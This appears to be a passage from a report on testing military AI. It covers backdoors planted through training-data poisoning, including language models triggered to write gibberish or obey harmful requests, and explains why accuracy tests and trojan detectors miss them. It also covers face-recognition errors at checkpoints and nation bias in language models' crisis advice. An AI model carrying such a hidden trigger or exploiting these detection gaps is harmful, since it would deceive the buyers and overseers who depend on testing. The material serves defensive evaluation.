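The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every size of model tested, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

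Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. In one, a model switched from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned existing chatbots, training them further on a smaller set of examples, and the chatbots then complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

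The study undermines the argument that a large training set is safe because it dilutes a few bad documents, but it does not show that 250 documents would compromise a fielded military system. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not have to get past a developer's filters. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and a more complex behaviour might need more examples.

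### Why accuracy tests pass a poisoned model

An attacker wants a poisoned model to do well on ordinary inputs, since otherwise nobody would field it. Souly and colleagues found that the chatbots they fine-tuned on poisoned data did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned ones.

A test reveals a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a marking that appears by chance on one vehicle in a million. The probability that a test of 10,000 random vehicle images contains it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. Even if the test did contain the marking, it would probably appear in only one image and lower the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which testers would attribute to ordinary error.

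The 3/*n* rule does not account for an enemy who knows the trigger. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the rule puts the failure rate below 0.03%, but such an enemy can paint the trigger on every launcher he owns, and the system could then miss nearly all of them.

Testers cannot try every possible trigger either. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word phrases, and a computer testing a million a second would need about ten billion years to try them all. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls such testing intractable. It notes that tests on held-out data can catch attacks that worsen a model's overall performance, which leaves undetected those that take effect only when a trigger appears.

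### What TrojAI found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up the TrojAI programme to look for triggers in finished models. The programme was designed for buyers who get a model from a third party and cannot see the training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, report that testers built 19,264 models over a series of rounds, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from small image classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams submitted detectors, which the testers ran on models the teams had never seen.

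The two most successful approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast and does not require running the model, but it works best when there are similar models for comparison, and it is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that would cause it. It was arguably the more successful of the two, though it takes far more computing.

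Detectors often failed on models from rounds other than the one they were built for. The testers ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from all three. One team's detector did well on its own round and poorly on the other two. Another team improved with practice, and some of the detectors it built for the last round also did well on the first and fairly well on the second. Detectors still worked when a model's architecture changed, but they were very sensitive to details of its training that a buyer may not know, such as the learning rate.

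Detectors also scored lower when triggers worked less reliably. The testers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On question-answering models, less reliable triggers lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Four detectors had perfect scores on a set of language models, but their scores varied widely on models with less reliable triggers, and the worst fell to about 0.5. The perfect scores were already weak evidence because the official test set had only 12 models. If six were clean, a detector that correctly cleared all six could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

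False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models can develop "natural trojans". A model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can flag this shortcut as sabotage. An enemy could exploit the shortcut much as it would a planted trojan, so a false alarm of this kind may still be worth investigating.

Reese and colleagues had not seen hidden triggers used outside research, and scans of models in public repositories found no coordinated attacks. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors often missed unfamiliar trojans. Buyers cannot rely on cleaning every model as a precaution, because the programme's repair methods weakened triggers but could not guarantee their complete removal. The repairs also usually reduced accuracy somewhat, even in models that had been clean.

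### What a buyer can check

A buyer has five main checks, and most of them tell him less when the vendor withholds the training data.

| Check | What it can reveal | If the vendor withholds the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Untrusted sources and unknown labellers | The buyer can read them but not verify them |
| Hashes | Files that changed after someone recorded the hash | Still work for the model file |
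| Label re-audit | Wrong labels and their rate | Works only on data the buyer holds |
| Trojan detector | Some hidden triggers | Still works if the buyer has the model's weights |
| Private test set | Learned mistakes, shortcuts and inflated scores | Still works |

Provenance records list where the data came from, who labelled and changed them, and which earlier model the developer started from. They are most useful for narrowing a search for bad data. If one contractor labelled all the images of launchers, auditors know whose work to sample. But an entry such as "public web pages" could cover millions of documents, and 250 bad ones would not stand out.

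A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single pixel or weight, the fingerprint changes too. Some datasets are spread over many outside servers, and Reese and colleagues warn that the servers' web domains can expire and pass to new owners who could alter the files. A hash recorded when curators approved the data would expose such a change, but not poisoning that happened before approval. A vendor who refuses to show the data can still hand over hashes of the files at delivery, so that investigators who later gain access can confirm they have the same files.

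To interpret a detector's scores, the buyer needs its false-alarm rate and a realistic estimate of how common trojans are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half of 1,000 models have trojans, as in TrojAI, it raises 450 correct flags and 25 false ones. If only one model in 1,000 has a trojan, it raises about 55 false flags for every correct one. When trojans are that rare, a flag should lead to closer inspection rather than automatic rejection. The buyer should also ask for scores on models like the one being bought, because detectors transferred poorly between rounds. If the vendor keeps the weights and offers the model only as an online service, the buyer cannot analyse them.

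A private test set is the best check on accidental errors when the vendor keeps the data secret. The buyer collects it independently and never shows it to the vendor, which makes duplicates of the training data unlikely and removes shortcuts such as the lawsuit codes. Its labels must be much better than the accuracy they are meant to confirm. If three people label each image independently and each is wrong 3% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong on

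3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.26%

of two-class images. A detector that is right 99% of the time would then score about 98.7%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a blurred picture can mislead all three. On a test range, the buyer can avoid the problem by recording which vehicle stood where.

A private test set will still miss a trigger that its makers did not think to include, so the buyer also needs protection in the field. The National Academies recommend software that monitors a model in use and responds if the model's performance drops. Testers can check the monitor with a simulated backdoor attack, making the model fail on purpose to see whether the monitor detects it. This test does not require the vendor's data. It should include failures confined to a few vehicles as well as a general failure, because a monitor that tracks only average performance could miss an attack on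 a handful of launchers.

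## Face recognition at military checkpoints

A system with a low average error rate can still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. This is especially serious when soldiers use its output to decide whom to detain, as Israeli forces reportedly did with face recognition in Gaza. Israeli officials have acknowledged that the software sometimes flagged the wrong people. Nobody has published how often this happened or to whom, so the best measurements of unequal errors come from civilian tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

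### The programme in Gaza

Frenkel (2024) revealed the programme in the New York Times article *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*, relying largely on anonymous Israeli intelligence officials. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, first used it to look for hostages taken by Hamas on 7 October 2023. After the ground offensive began, the army increasingly used it to find anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza*.

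The programme combined software from the Israeli company Corsight with Google Photos, a consumer product that groups pictures by face. ITC.ua's *Israel has launched a massive facial recognition program in the Gaza Strip* reports that the army also set up checkpoints with face-recognition cameras to expand its database. In November 2023 the UN's humanitarian office reported that displaced Palestinians had to show their IDs and undergo what appeared to be a face scan, according to the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point.

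The best-known person the system flagged is the poet Mosab Abu Toha. Soldiers called him out of a crowd at a checkpoint, blindfolded him and took him away for interrogation. Officials told Frenkel that cameras had recognised his face and that he was on a list of wanted people. He said he had no ties to Hamas, and the army released him about two days later. One officer said the technology had wrongly flagged other civilians as wanted militants.

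The army would not discuss its operations but said it tried to minimise harm to uninvolved people. Corsight declined to comment. Google told The New York Times that Photos does not identify unknown people, but that would not matter if the army supplied the names itself. Google would not comment on the military's use of the product, according to *Google Won't Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software*. The three officials who disclosed the programme said they considered it a misuse of time and resources.

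None of these accounts gives the number of people scanned, the length of the list or the number of wrong alerts. A count of wrongful detentions alone would not give an error rate. A hundred wrong alerts would mean a false-alarm rate of 1% if the cameras had scanned 10,000 people, but only 0.01% if they had scanned a million. It is also unknown whether false alarms were more common among women, children or old people than among young men.

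### How unequal errors arise

Face-recognition software converts each face into a set of numbers and compares that set with the ones on file, called the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software reports a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more misses.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that most systems apply one threshold to everyone because they cannot adjust it according to who is in the picture. But two strangers from one group may typically get higher similarity scores than two strangers from another. Suppose strangers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging 20 in group A and 30 in group B. With a threshold of 50, about 0.13% of comparisons between strangers in group A would produce a false match,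 against 2.3% in group B, which is about 17 times the rate.

One cause of such shifts is having too few faces from a group in the training data. A model trained on such data may not learn the features that distinguish the group's members, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists this as a possible cause of false matches even between excellent photographs. Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. Grother (2026), who runs NIST's face-recognition tests, notes in *Face Recognition* that many algorithms produce more false matches on East Asian faces, but some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates on Chinese faces.

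Poor images mainly cause misses. Underexposure hides detail in dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height films tall or short people at an angle. Very small images can also cause false matches. In one example from Grother, a face 32 by 24 pixels got a high score against a stranger. Soldiers in Gaza worked with grainy drone footage as well as checkpoint cameras. Corsight claimed that its technology could identify people with less than half the face visible, but an officer told Frenkel that it struggled with grainy footage and obscured faces. Corsight's claim means little without a false-alarm rate, because a vendor can get more matches by lowering the threshold.

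A third cause is mistakes in the list itself. Israeli officers identified suspects from security cameras and videos posted by Hamas, and with help from Palestinian prisoners. A frightened prisoner may name the wrong man. If Abu Toha was innocent, the software had recognised him correctly and the mistake was in the list. As with the Minab record, a test scored against the list would not detect the mistake. Mistakes can also multiply if officers treat an arrest as proof that the person belonged on the list, then use that to justify adding his friends.

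The make-up of the list matters too, because false matches are mostly between people of the same sex and similar origin. NIST gives a formula for the false-alarm rate of group *i*, which is approximately

*f*ᵢ ≈ Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ × *n*ⱼ

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is the chance that someone from group *i* falsely matches one person from group *j*, and *n*ⱼ is the number of people from group *j* on the list. The approximation works when *f*ᵢ is small and the software compares the face with every entry separately, which not all algorithms do.

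Suppose a watchlist contains 9,500 men and 500 women, and the chance of falsely matching a person to any one entry is one in a million if they are the same sex and zero otherwise. The false-alarm rate is then about 0.95% for men and 0.05% for women. Men are 19 times as likely to trigger a false alarm, even though the algorithm is as good at telling men apart as it is at telling women apart. Retraining the algorithm would not remove this gap, because it comes from the makeup of the list.

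### What NIST has measured

NIST's first major study of these differences, in 2019, used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, according to NIST's announcement. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. But for the most accurate algorithms that search a whole gallery, the differences in false alarms were "undetectable", according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

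NIST now publishes continuing results for gallery searches. In the test it described in December 2025, algorithms search visa-style photographs against border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults. The test groups people by sex and by four regions of birth: East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. For each algorithm, testers set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery produce a false alarm, then apply the same threshold to everyone else.

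With one algorithm, the false-alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women, which implies that roughly 40% of searches for East Asian women gave a false alarm. Part of the gap arose because the gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. Adjusting for this would still leave the rate for East Asian women about 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

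The best developers have therefore greatly reduced the gap, although the 2019 and 2025 tests are too different to show exactly how much. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports that in 2022 the French company claimed near-identical false-match rates between groups. But NIST still finds that leading algorithms generally distribute errors unevenly, with larger gaps in false alarms than in misses. A buyer cannot assume that a particular algorithm has a small gap, and the result for one version may not hold for the next.

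Differences can be even larger when testers also group people by age. Grother reports on a 2023 algorithm that falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. These rates are for single comparisons, and a search against a long list makes many comparisons.

American shops and police forces provide some evidence from actual use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that US regulators found false alarms at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. It also counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 resulting from face-recognition errors. In one case, police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the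 suspect was not pregnant. Police failed to use this footage to rule out the match, and a soldier at a checkpoint will often have less information to check a match against.

### Testing each group separately

A disaggregated test reports error rates for each group or condition as well as the average. Assessors measure false alarms with people who are not on the watchlist and misses with people who are, using the same match threshold, cameras and watchlist length that the soldiers will use. They should report both rates for each group with confidence bounds, the ratio between the groups' rates, and which group has the worst results.

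The following illustration has two groups of 10,000 people. Five people in each group are truly listed, and the system catches all of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Wrong alerts | About 10 | About 100 |
| 95% interval for the false-alarm rate | 0.05% to 0.18% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Correct alerts | 5 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 33% | 5% |

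The average false-alarm rate, 0.55%, doesn't match the rate for either group. Group B's rate is 10 times group A's, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 19, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. A soldier who detains everyone the system flags will detain two harmless people for each listed person in group A, and 20 for each listed person in group B.

The absence of misses is much weaker evidence, since five trials without a miss show only that a group's miss rate is below about 45%. Assessors should add volunteers' photographs to a test copy of the list and measure how often the system recognises them at the checkpoint, rather than wait for wanted people to walk past the cameras.

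With more than two groups, it helps to have a single figure for how unequal the rates are. NIST divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups have false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 1%, the geometric mean is

(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.18%

and the worst rate is 5.6 times as high. The ordinary mean is 0.325%, which would make the ratio only 3.1, because the bad group pulls up the average it is compared with. But a low ratio is no guarantee of a good system, since four groups with a false-alarm rate of 20% each would get a perfect score. Assessors need to report the rates as well.

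Each group needs a large enough sample. By the 3/*n* rule, assessors need about 3,000 trials without a false alarm to show that a group's rate is below 0.1%. If one false alarm occurs, they need about 4,700. Eight groups would require at least 24,000 trials, and dividing each group into five age bands would raise the total to 120,000. Each trial should use a different person so that the trials are independent.

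Assessors can collect this many false-alarm trials without setting up a checkpoint by running stored photographs through the system in bulk, as NIST recommends. The photographs need to resemble those the checkpoint cameras will take, because results from posed portraits may not apply to them. In one set of NIST results that the Bipartisan Policy Center describes, 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate on posed photographs, but none reached that accuracy on unposed ones.

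Small samples can also make an algorithm look biased against a group when it isn't. Suppose 40 groups all have a true false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and assessors run 1,000 trials on each. They should expect one false alarm per group on average, but there is a better than even chance that at least one group will have four or more. They should retest that group on new photographs before calling the algorithm biased against it.

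If the gap is real, the simplest remedy is to raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate is acceptable for the worst-affected group. NIST recommends this, but the system will then miss more listed people in every group. An army that considers the extra misses too dangerous can look for a better algorithm or let fewer alerts lead directly to arrest. A soldier's comparison of the two faces is a weak safeguard. Grother notes that software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially people who are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar ethnic group.

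### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

Equal false-alarm rates across groups seem desirable, because a harmless person's group should not make him more likely to face arrest. A soldier may care more that an alert is equally reliable whichever group the person belongs to. These aims conflict when base rates differ, meaning that a larger share of one group is actually on the list.

Let *b* be the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are right is

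*b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

If *m* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the shares must differ too, unless the system misses everyone or never raises a false alarm.

For example, suppose 5 of 10,000 people in group A are listed and 50 of 10,000 in group C. The system flags all of them and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for both groups. In group A, 5 of 15 alerts (33%) are correct. In group C, 50 of 60 (83%) are correct. A soldier who treats every alert alike will be wrong about a much larger share of the people flagged in group A, even though unlisted people in both groups face the same risk of a false alarm.

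To make the alerts equally reliable, with 33% of them correct in each group, the army could let group C's false-alarm rate rise to 1%. Harmless people in group C would then be ten times as likely to trigger an alert as those in group A. Or it could keep the false-alarm rates equal and catch only 5 of the 50 listed people in group C, which would defeat the purpose of the checkpoint. Better software would reduce the conflict by lowering both error rates, but only perfect software or equal base rates would remove it.

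For detention, the false-alarm rate should probably be the main measure of fairness, since it describes the risk to people who have done nothing. But commanders also need to know what share of alerts are correct to decide what soldiers may do after one. If only 5% are correct, an alert might justify checking a person's papers, but hardly blindfolding him. This share is harder to establish before deployment because it depends on the base rate, which nobody knows at a new checkpoint. Assessors can instead calculate the share for several plausible base rates.

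### People missing from the tests

Even NIST's tests provide little direct evidence of how well face recognition works in Gaza. The gallery test includes only adults, none of them born in an Arab country. NIST chose countries with little recent migration between continents and many available photographs, which is sensible for a scientific comparison but leaves out many places where armies fight.

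Children are one of the most important gaps. NIST finds more false alarms among the very young, and children's faces also change quickly. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the photograph on file was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Facial injuries also still cause errors, and a war will produce many of them. Scarves, veils and beards could cause errors too if the training photographs seldom showed them.

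The same problem affects software that recognises whole people or objects. A detector trained on soldiers with rifles may mistake a farmer's hoe, a cameraman's tripod or a disabled man's crutch for a weapon. It may also fail to recognise someone as a person if he is in a wheelchair, or crawling because he has lost a leg. If the software is meant to warn soldiers that civilians are near a target, such a miss could be fatal.

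Armies have little test data on children and disabled people because they mostly photograph their own soldiers. Photographing everyone at a checkpoint may improve the test, but it extends the surveillance the army is supposed to be assessing, and civilians in a war zone cannot easily refuse. Paid volunteers are a better source, although they may not look or dress like the local population.

For rare groups, assessors may have to accept weaker bounds. For example, if they recruited 300 people who use crutches or wheelchairs and the system made no mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate for that group would be about 1%. For a group with no test data, the upper bound is 100%. Assessors should report this rather than apply the average error rate to that group, so that the commander can forbid use of the system on its members.

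### When unequal treatment is lawful

Military systems are meant to treat some groups unequally. The laws of war let soldiers attack enemy combatants but protect civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. A detector that flags 90% of enemy soldiers in uniform and 1% of civilians treats the two groups very differently, as its makers intended.

In the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) background paper *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Blanchard and Bruun treat bias as skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different treatment according to characteristics such as race, gender or class. They trace it to society and to how a system is developed and used, so an unbiased dataset would not be enough to prevent it.

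The word "unjustifiably" is hard to apply. An officer might argue that men of fighting age should trigger more alerts because more of them are fighters. If the base rates really differ, a lower threshold for these men could catch more fighters with the same total number of false alarms. But harmless young men would face more false alarms because of other people's conduct, and the base rate estimate may come from earlier arrests that were biased. Being a man of fighting age may justify a closer check, but it does not make someone a lawful target.

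Assessors can separate much of the intended difference in flag rates from the unintended by comparing people of the same legal status. Suppose a system flags 1% of civilian shopkeepers and 6% of civilian shepherds, who carry sticks and walk in open country. Everyone in this comparison is a civilian, so the sixfold gap does not reflect a distinction between fighters and civilians. Assessors should treat the gap as bias unless the commander can explain before deployment why the task requires it.

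## Language models that advise in crises

When a staff officer asks a language model whether his country should blockade a port, experts may reasonably disagree about the answer. Unlike a face-recognition match, the model's advice has no ground truth to check it against. The advice can still be biased, for example if the model recommends force to one country and patience to another in the same situation without good reason. Testers can look for such bias by changing only the countries' names in the prompt and comparing the answers.

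### The foreign-policy benchmark

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, or standard set of questions, for comparing models on foreign policy. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. The benchmark has 400 scenarios, 100 in each of four categories.

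| Category | What the model chooses between |
|---|---|
| Escalation | Using force or not, sometimes with a threat as a middle option |
| Intervention | Staying out of another country's war, disaster or politics, or getting involved |
| Cooperation | Joining, keeping and enforcing agreements, or declining to |
| Alliance dynamics | Balancing against a powerful state, or siding with it, leaving it to others or seeking dominance |

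In one escalation scenario, Actor A declares its border treaty with Actor B void. The disputed area contains important natural resources, and analysts believe A's forces there could at least match B's. The model has to advise A to either accept the treaty or send troops to occupy the area. The researchers replaced A and B with pairs of real countries, including India and Pakistan, the United States and Mexico, and France and Germany. Substitutions like these turned the 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions.

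The models tested were Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2 72B. When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time. No model advised China, India or Russia to use force that often. Claude and GPT-4o were the least likely to recommend escalation. The models tended to recommend less intervention to China and Russia than to the other three countries.

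A later version, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), added DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models. All eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*.

The options offered also affected the results. Gemini often recommended force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but it mostly chose a threat when the researchers offered one. A tester who offered only force or inaction would have called Gemini hawkish, even though it might have seemed moderate with a threat as a third option.

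Some scenarios applied only to certain countries, which could have created differences even without bias. Jensen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the scenarios that all five main countries shared, and got largely the same results.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all seven of the original models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and has five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. This table shows how often the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

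| State advised | Average of all models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8% | 55.0% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 8.9% | 34.6% |
| Russia | 16.9% | 10.8% | 28.1% |
| France | 16.8% | 9.0% | 26.6% |
| Britain | 13.8% | 8.5% | 22.4% |
| China | 12.3% | 6.4% | 19.6% |
| India | 11.2% | 6.0% | 16.3% |
| Israel | 11.2% | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| United States | 9.6% | 5.5% | 12.6% |

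Advice still varies with the model and the country, but the countries rank differently. The United States, which got some of the most aggressive advice in the 2025 benchmark, has the lowest rate of nuclear advice here. The first benchmark measured conventional force and this one counts only nuclear options, so the difference does not show that newer models have reversed the earlier bias. Perhaps models advising the United States suggest fewer nuclear threats because its conventional forces are so strong. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its escalation answers.

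### How slanted advice arises

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then tune it to answer questions the way they want. Bias could come from either stage. If the training text contains many American debates about air strikes and few Chinese ones, a model may learn to associate air strikes with the United States.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven language models before and after tuning. They described clashes between two countries to each model and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before tuning and favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, and all three Western models moved away from it.

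The title claims more than these results can support. If each of the seven models were equally likely to move towards or away from its maker's side, at least six would still move the same way about 12.5% of the time. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a multiple-choice question may not reveal an untuned model's bias. Still, the Qwen result is good evidence that tuning can create a strong preference. A buyer should therefore test the tuned version it will use, because the balance of the training text is a poor guide to the model's advice.

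The language of the question can also affect which country a model favours. Mistral, a French model, favoured France only when the researchers asked in French. But in English it gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%, so the comparison is unreliable.

Small additions to a scenario can also change the advice. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. These sentences raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

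Deadlines may have a larger effect. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of invented nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 reached at least the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

### The swap test

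A swap test measures how much of the difference in advice comes from the country's name.

1. Testers write a scenario with placeholders for the countries. It must be plausible for every country they plan to insert, so a blockade scenario needs countries with navies.
2. They write the possible answers and fix a scale before seeing any results, such as 0 for no force, 1 for a threat and 2 for the use of force.
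3. They insert the country names and change nothing else.
4. They ask each version many times, in a new session each time and with the answers in random order, because models can favour an answer for its position in the list.
5. They score the answers and count refusals separately.
6. Within each scenario, they subtract one country's average score from the other's. They then average these differences over all the scenarios.

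Each prompt needs to be run several times because models answer inconsistently. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An evaluator who ran each prompt once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the country's name.

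In the following illustration, testers ask about countries X and Y 20 times each in five scenarios.

| Scenario | Average score, X | Average score, Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border treaty | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Seized ship | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cyberattack | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Airspace incursion | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Blockade | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The average difference is 0.3, so the model seems to give X more aggressive advice. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.354, and the multiplier for a 95% margin with five scenarios is 2.78. The margin is therefore

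2.78 × 0.354 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.44

The true difference could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.74, so the test has not shown that the model treats X and Y differently across scenarios of this kind.

A careless tester might treat the 100 answers about each country as 100 independent trials. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.7, this would give a margin of only

1.96 × √(0.7²/100 + 0.7²/100) ≈ 0.19

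The difference would then look statistically significant, even though the 20 answers to the blockade question all depend on the same port, wording and options. Asking it another thousand times would measure the model's response to that question more precisely, but would show almost nothing about its response to a different crisis. With 20 scenarios and the same average and spread, the margin would shrink to about 0.17, and the difference would be convincing.

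Both benchmarks by Jensen and colleagues average the answers within each scenario, then give every scenario equal weight. In the 2025 benchmark, a few scenarios fitted so many pairs of countries that they appeared more than 1,500 times, while most appeared fewer than 100. Without equal weighting, those few could have dominated the results.

The scale is a matter of judgement. Scoring answers 0, 1 and 2 assumes that the step from a threat to an attack is no bigger than the step from nothing to a threat. Testers should also report the share of answers that got each score, so that readers who reject the scale can still use the results.

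Testers also need to check that the model is responding to the countries rather than to the form of the question. Bladon and Bent reversed the order of the countries and also asked which one had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours one country should change its answer when asked this opposite question. Only 31 of their 79 scenarios passed a strict version of this check, but a looser version that kept 75 gave results in the same direction.

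### When countries differ in fact

The main objection to the swap test is that a country's name carries information. Pakistan's strategy includes the threat of early nuclear use against a conventional attack, while China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A good adviser would take such differences into account. In a sample of answers about China that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, 25% mentioned its no-first-use promise. They conclude that differences between countries in their benchmark are not evidence of bias, because identifying bias would require a neutral reference point.

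Countries' actual behavior is one possible reference point. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used UN Security Council records. In one test, it had four fairly small or older models vote on 66 failed resolutions as the representative of each permanent member, and compared their votes with the real ones. Across all five tests, the models generally made the United States, Britain and France look more supportive than the reference, and China and Russia more opposed.

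Some of the bias measured against this baseline may be ignorance. If a country voted against a resolution, a wrong guess can only make it look more supportive, and if it voted in favour, a wrong guess can only make it look more opposed. In another test, the researchers told the models that a permanent member had vetoed a resolution that had in fact passed, and asked which one. The models tended to name Russia, but this may be the best guess because Russia uses its veto often. Each country's share of real vetoes would be a better baseline for this test.

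Voting records are also better suited to judging predictions than advice, because a model that always recommended the vote a country had cast would match the record perfectly, even when that vote was a mistake.

Human experts are a better reference for advice. Testers can give a panel of experts the same scenarios, with the same country names swapped, and compare how much the experts' recommendations and the model's differ between countries. Suppose a model advises country X to use force in 60% of cases and country Y in 40%, while experts do so in 45% and 35%. The model's gap is 20 percentage points and the experts' is 10, so expert judgement would explain about half of the model's gap.

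Each expert should see only one version of a scenario, because someone who sees both will notice the swap. The method therefore needs many experts. With 100 experts for each version of a single scenario, the experts' 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 730 experts per version. Having each expert answer several different scenarios would reduce the number needed. The panel should also include people from several countries, since a panel of only American officers may share the bias that the testers are looking for.

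So far, researchers have mostly compared the overall choices of humans and models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US-China war game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with student teams that faced the same choices in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so the second-round figures are about what random guessing would produce. The students were not experts, and low agreement with them does not mean a model was wrong.

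### From multiple choice to a staff's work

A staff officer usually gives a model documents, asks it for a draft plan and argues with it about the result. He seldom asks it to choose from a list of answers. Researchers use fixed answers because they are easy to count and compare, but a model's choice among them may not predict what it would write in a plan.

Jensen and colleagues partly tested whether fixed answers capture a model's advice by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions and asking for an alternative. The models took this option in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. Their alternatives usually combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. For 28 of the 40 alternatives, at least one of two reviewers matched the alternative to the answer the model had most often chosen before. The fixed answers therefore captured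 the general direction of the advice fairly well, but they left out the conditions, which may matter most to a commander.

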